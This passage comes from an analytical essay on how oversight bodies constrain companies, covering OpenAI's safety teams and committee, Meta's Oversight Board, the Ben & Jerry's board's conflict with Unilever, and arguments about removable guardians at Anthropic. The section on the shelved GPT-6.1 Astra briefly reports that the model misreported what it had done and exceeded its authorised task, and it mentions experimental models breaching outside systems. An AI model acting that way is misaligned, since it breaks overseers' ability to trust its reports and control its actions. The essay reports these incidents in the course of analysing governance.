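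| Mission Alignment | Explaining OpenAI's mission to staff and the public | February 2026 | Its head took a new post as chief futurist; others joined different teams |

These teams had different jobs, and only some of their work was oversight. Superalignment received the clearest promise. When OpenAI launched the team in July 2023, it pledged to give it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned ten months later and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

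Once OpenAI had dispersed its Superalignment team, it no longer had a group whose leaders could complain that they had not received the promised fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured. Spreading safety researchers across a company can still be sensible, because they may have more influence when they work beside the people who build the products.

The leaders' departure also drew attention to how OpenAI treated people who left. In May 2024 Vox reported that former employees who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the terms. Until then, a former employee's silence was poor evidence that they were satisfied with how OpenAI handled safety.

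### Who decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. The model sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking.

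The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee could have halted the release, but there is no public sign that it did. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision for the company, and Rai attributes it to OpenAI without mentioning the committee. The simplest reading is that management made the decision based on its own tests.

That reading could be wrong, because the committee may have asked for the delay in private, or managers may have shelved the model because they expected the committee to block it. Either way, the committee would have changed what OpenAI did without leaving a public trace. Managers also had their own reasons to be careful, since OpenAI was already under scrutiny for incidents in which its experimental models had breached outside systems.

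Shelving the model is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes forgo a planned launch, but weak evidence that the committee can force the company to. OpenAI could make such cases easier to judge by publishing which releases the committee reviewed and whether it asked for changes.

### Meta's board and the level at which Meta decides

Meta must obey its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts and accounts, but it may reject the board's advice on policy. The board's most famous case concerned Donald Trump. Facebook suspended his account indefinitely the day after his supporters attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, and then asked the board to review the decision.

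In May 2021 the board upheld the suspension but objected that Facebook's rules did not provide for indefinite suspensions. It gave Facebook six months to choose a proportionate penalty. In June Facebook set a two-year suspension and published rules for similar cases, and it restored the account in early 2023. The board made Facebook replace an improvised penalty with a defined one, but Facebook chose its length.

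Facebook may have found this ruling easy to accept, since it had already suspended Trump and the board's support gave it some defense against critics. It was less cooperative about its own role in the events of January, refusing to answer seven of the board's 46 questions, including some about whether its platform's design had made Trump's posts more visible.

In June 2023 Meta's Oversight Board ordered the company to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. The board also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video, as the ruling required, but did not follow the advice to suspend him.

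The board had no vote on Meta's biggest content decision in recent years because it was a change of policy. On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its US fact-checking programme and relax its rules on speech about subjects such as immigration and gender. Later that month Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension that the board had upheld.

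In April 2025, the board criticised Meta's haste in making these changes and ordered it to take down three posts that had supported riots in Britain the previous summer. It also asked Meta to assess how the new policies affected human rights, but the changes stayed in force.

Meta did not punish the Oversight Board for its criticism and has since extended the board's funding to 2028, though at a much lower rate. Meta had little reason to get rid of the board, because Meta still decides what the rules are, however often the board overrules it on particular posts. It can therefore bypass the board without breaking any promise.

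### How Unilever got round the Ben & Jerry's directors

The most detailed record of a conflict between an oversight body and the company it oversees comes from Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an unusual board on which nine of the eleven seats went to independent directors. Those nine chose one another, and only a majority of them could ask for one to be removed. They were responsible for the company's social mission and could stop its chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways that damaged the brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive and kept control of finances and operations.

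In July 2021 the directors decided, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's ice cream should not be sold in the Israeli-occupied territories. The company told Avi Zinger, who made and sold the ice cream in Israel under licence, that it would not renew his licence at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a promise to the announcement that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel. The directors told NBC they had not agreed to that promise.

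Several American states then sold their holdings in Unilever, including $111 million of shares held by New York's pension fund. Unilever also faced lawsuits and an Israeli investigation. In June 2022 it settled with Zinger, overriding the directors without removing any of them. The settlement gave him the permanent right to run the business in Israel and the territories under Hebrew and Arabic versions of the name.

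The directors sued, and in December 2022 Unilever agreed to pay $5 million over two years to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. It also promised to buy almonds from Palestinian growers. But Unilever had to approve each payment, and when it rejected Mittal's first choices, an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. The directors sued again in 2024. In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity the company had long supported, saying the foundation's trustees had resisted an audit.

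Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum then amended Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit directors to nine years, counting years already served, which ended the terms of Mittal and two others. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, leaving only the two company appointees on the board.

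The lawsuit continued after the directors had gone. Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* that the foundation won permission to join it, while Magnum maintained that its changes followed the merger agreement. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed major parts of the case in August.

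Days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new directors to the board and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Co-founder Ben Cohen says the company added the directors improperly, according to *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn* (Wells-Spackman, 2026). Some claims about who controls the company are still before the court.

The owners dealt with directors they supposedly could not remove by selling the business in dispute, cutting off money, and finally reconstituting the board. Before Magnum changed the bylaws, *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025) had found that the board's control over its own membership was surprisingly resilient and gave much better protection than the owner's contractual promises. Even so, the arrangement lasted 25 years, far longer than any AI developer's oversight body has existed.

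### The argument for guardians whom investors can remove

Fried and Reiter use Ben & Jerry's as a warning about OpenAI and Anthropic. All three companies have had what they call guardians, people who choose their own successors and may put a social mission ahead of investors' profits. The usual criticism is that guardians will do too little, because founders, investors and employees with shares all press them to give way. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may also do too much:

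1. A mission such as benefiting humanity is too vague for a company to reward guardians for achieving it.
2. If investors cannot remove the guardians, the guardians answer to nobody.
3. They may then act in ways that hurt investors and also set back their own mission.
4. If a large majority of investors can remove them, the fear of removal will discourage unreasonable action.

For the third step, they point out that the Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to stop sales, but the sales passed to a seller whom nobody could stop. OpenAI's directors thought Altman could not be trusted with safety, but he stayed and most of them left the board. Sutskever and Murati later left OpenAI to found competing companies. For the fourth step, they cite what they call a kill switch, a clause that let a supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders end its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

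Fried expects guardians to back down when investors strongly object, because "they don't want to be thrown out" (quoted in Gioino 2026, *Harvard Law*). He acknowledges that nobody has yet tested Anthropic's arrangement. In their paper, he and Reiter accept that the clause makes the trustees more likely to do too little. They do not claim to know whether society would be better off if nobody could remove OpenAI's guardians. Fried discloses that he has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

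The best part of the argument is that an overseer with a legal right to act may forget to consider what will happen after it acts. A trustee who knows that stockholders can end the trust has to prepare evidence and find allies before confronting the company. OpenAI's directors might have done better if they had felt the same need.

### Testing the argument

Some of the damage that Fried and Reiter attribute to the Ben & Jerry's directors probably had other causes. They report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, but they also note that it published disappointing results then, and the article they cite attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement the following year, but by then he had also failed in a large takeover bid, and an activist investor had joined his board.

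It is also slightly oversimplified to say that both boards achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Zinger was already selling Ben & Jerry's in the territories before the directors acted. Afterwards he had a permanent right to do so, which was a real defeat for them, but he did not get the English version of the trademark. At OpenAI, safety researchers might have left even if the board had not dismissed Altman, because they disagreed with him about how fast to go.

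Three companies are too few to show that removable oversight bodies do better. Ben & Jerry's went about 21 years before its open break with Unilever, and OpenAI's 2019 structure went less than five years before one. That is two breaks in roughly 26 years, or about 8 per cent a year. At that rate, Anthropic's trust would have about a 78 per cent chance of getting through its first three years without an open break. Its quiet record so far is therefore to be expected whether or not being removable helps.

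Fried and Reiter reasonably leave out companies such as Hershey, the chocolate maker. A charitable trust controls Hershey but uses its profits to run a school, so the trust wants roughly what investors want. Including such companies would make the sample larger but add little evidence about guardians whose mission conflicts with profit.

The line between guardians who can be removed and those who cannot is also less clear than the argument requires. OpenAI's investors had no vote on the board, yet within a week all but one of the directors who had dismissed Altman were leaving it. Magnum displaced the Ben & Jerry's directors by changing the bylaws. Fried and Reiter reply that the legality of that change is disputed, and that for more than four years everyone behaved as if the directors were secure. Their reply fairly describes how the directors saw their position, but if the court upholds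 the change, the directors were always less secure than they thought.

A more serious problem is that investors could in good faith use the kill switch to remove trustees who think a model is dangerous, if the investors think it is safe and very profitable. Fried and Reiter doubt that investors would use the switch if humanity were really at risk, because they would share the trustees' concern or fear public criticism. But the two groups are most likely to clash when they disagree about how great the risk is.

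Trustees who foresee this may keep quiet about the most profitable model and object only to smaller things. Any body that the overseen party can close may survive this way, by letting through what that party wants most. The trustees might also tell themselves that they are saving the trust for a more important dispute, and they could reason the same way in every dispute. An outsider could not distinguish this from the sensible moderation that Fried and Reiter hope for.

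Removable overseers do not always moderate themselves. Axon could ignore or replace its ethics board, but the members, who had careers elsewhere and did not depend on Axon, criticised the company publicly, and most of them quit. By contrast, the pollution auditors in Gujarat needed the plants' business and reported what their clients wanted. Anthropic's trustees, like Axon's board members, have other jobs and no financial stake in the company, so fear for their own income is unlikely to silence them, but fear of losing the trust itself might.

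Fried and Reiter also wrote before Anthropic changed its share classes for its stock market listing. If Mowshowitz is right about who can now overrule the trust, the kill switch has passed from investors to insiders. Making trustees fear the managers they are supposed to check would be a poor way to keep the trustees reasonable.

### Whose side employees and customers take

In most of these disputes, people outside the formal structure had more influence than the legal rules. Employees ended Google's council and defeated OpenAI's board. Publicity helped stop Axon's drone. States and investors made it expensive for Unilever to respect the decision of Ben & Jerry's directors.

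None of these groups supports oversight for its own sake. Google's employees disliked a member of the council, while OpenAI's wanted their chief executive back and had shares to protect. A developer has more to lose by closing an oversight body if employees would leave in protest, but the overseer cannot assume they would. It has to explain its work to them beforehand, which is difficult if its members must keep what they know about the company's models secret.

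Outside pressure also tends to be brief. The anger over Axon's drone was strongest in the first few days, and Axon returned to facial recognition more than three years later. The owners of Ben & Jerry's could wait too. Unilever fought the directors for over four years before Magnum displaced them. An overseer that relies on publicity needs a way to attract attention again when the company tries a second time.

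### Disputes settled in private

These episodes became public because the two sides failed to settle them privately. An overseer that persuaded a developer to change its plans would normally have little reason to announce it, and the developer would have even less. The public record therefore underrepresents cases in which oversight succeeded.

Ben & Jerry's is a rare example of what is missing. In 2008 its chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The independent directors objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever agreed to keep the factory open. The public knows about this mainly because the directors described it in their 2022 lawsuit. They wrote that account to help win the case, but if it is accurate, the board had its clearest effect on Unilever during the two decades when the two seemed to outsiders to be getting along.

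A private settlement can also hide the fact that an oversight body gave in. During the same two decades, the directors sometimes considered suing Unilever for breaking the merger agreement but did not. They may have got what they wanted by threatening to sue, or they may have given up.

The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee, neither of which has had a public clash with its company. Each could publish, after a delay, how often it objected and how often the company changed course. These counts would reveal no technical secrets, though a company might respond by settling disagreements before anyone recorded them as objections.
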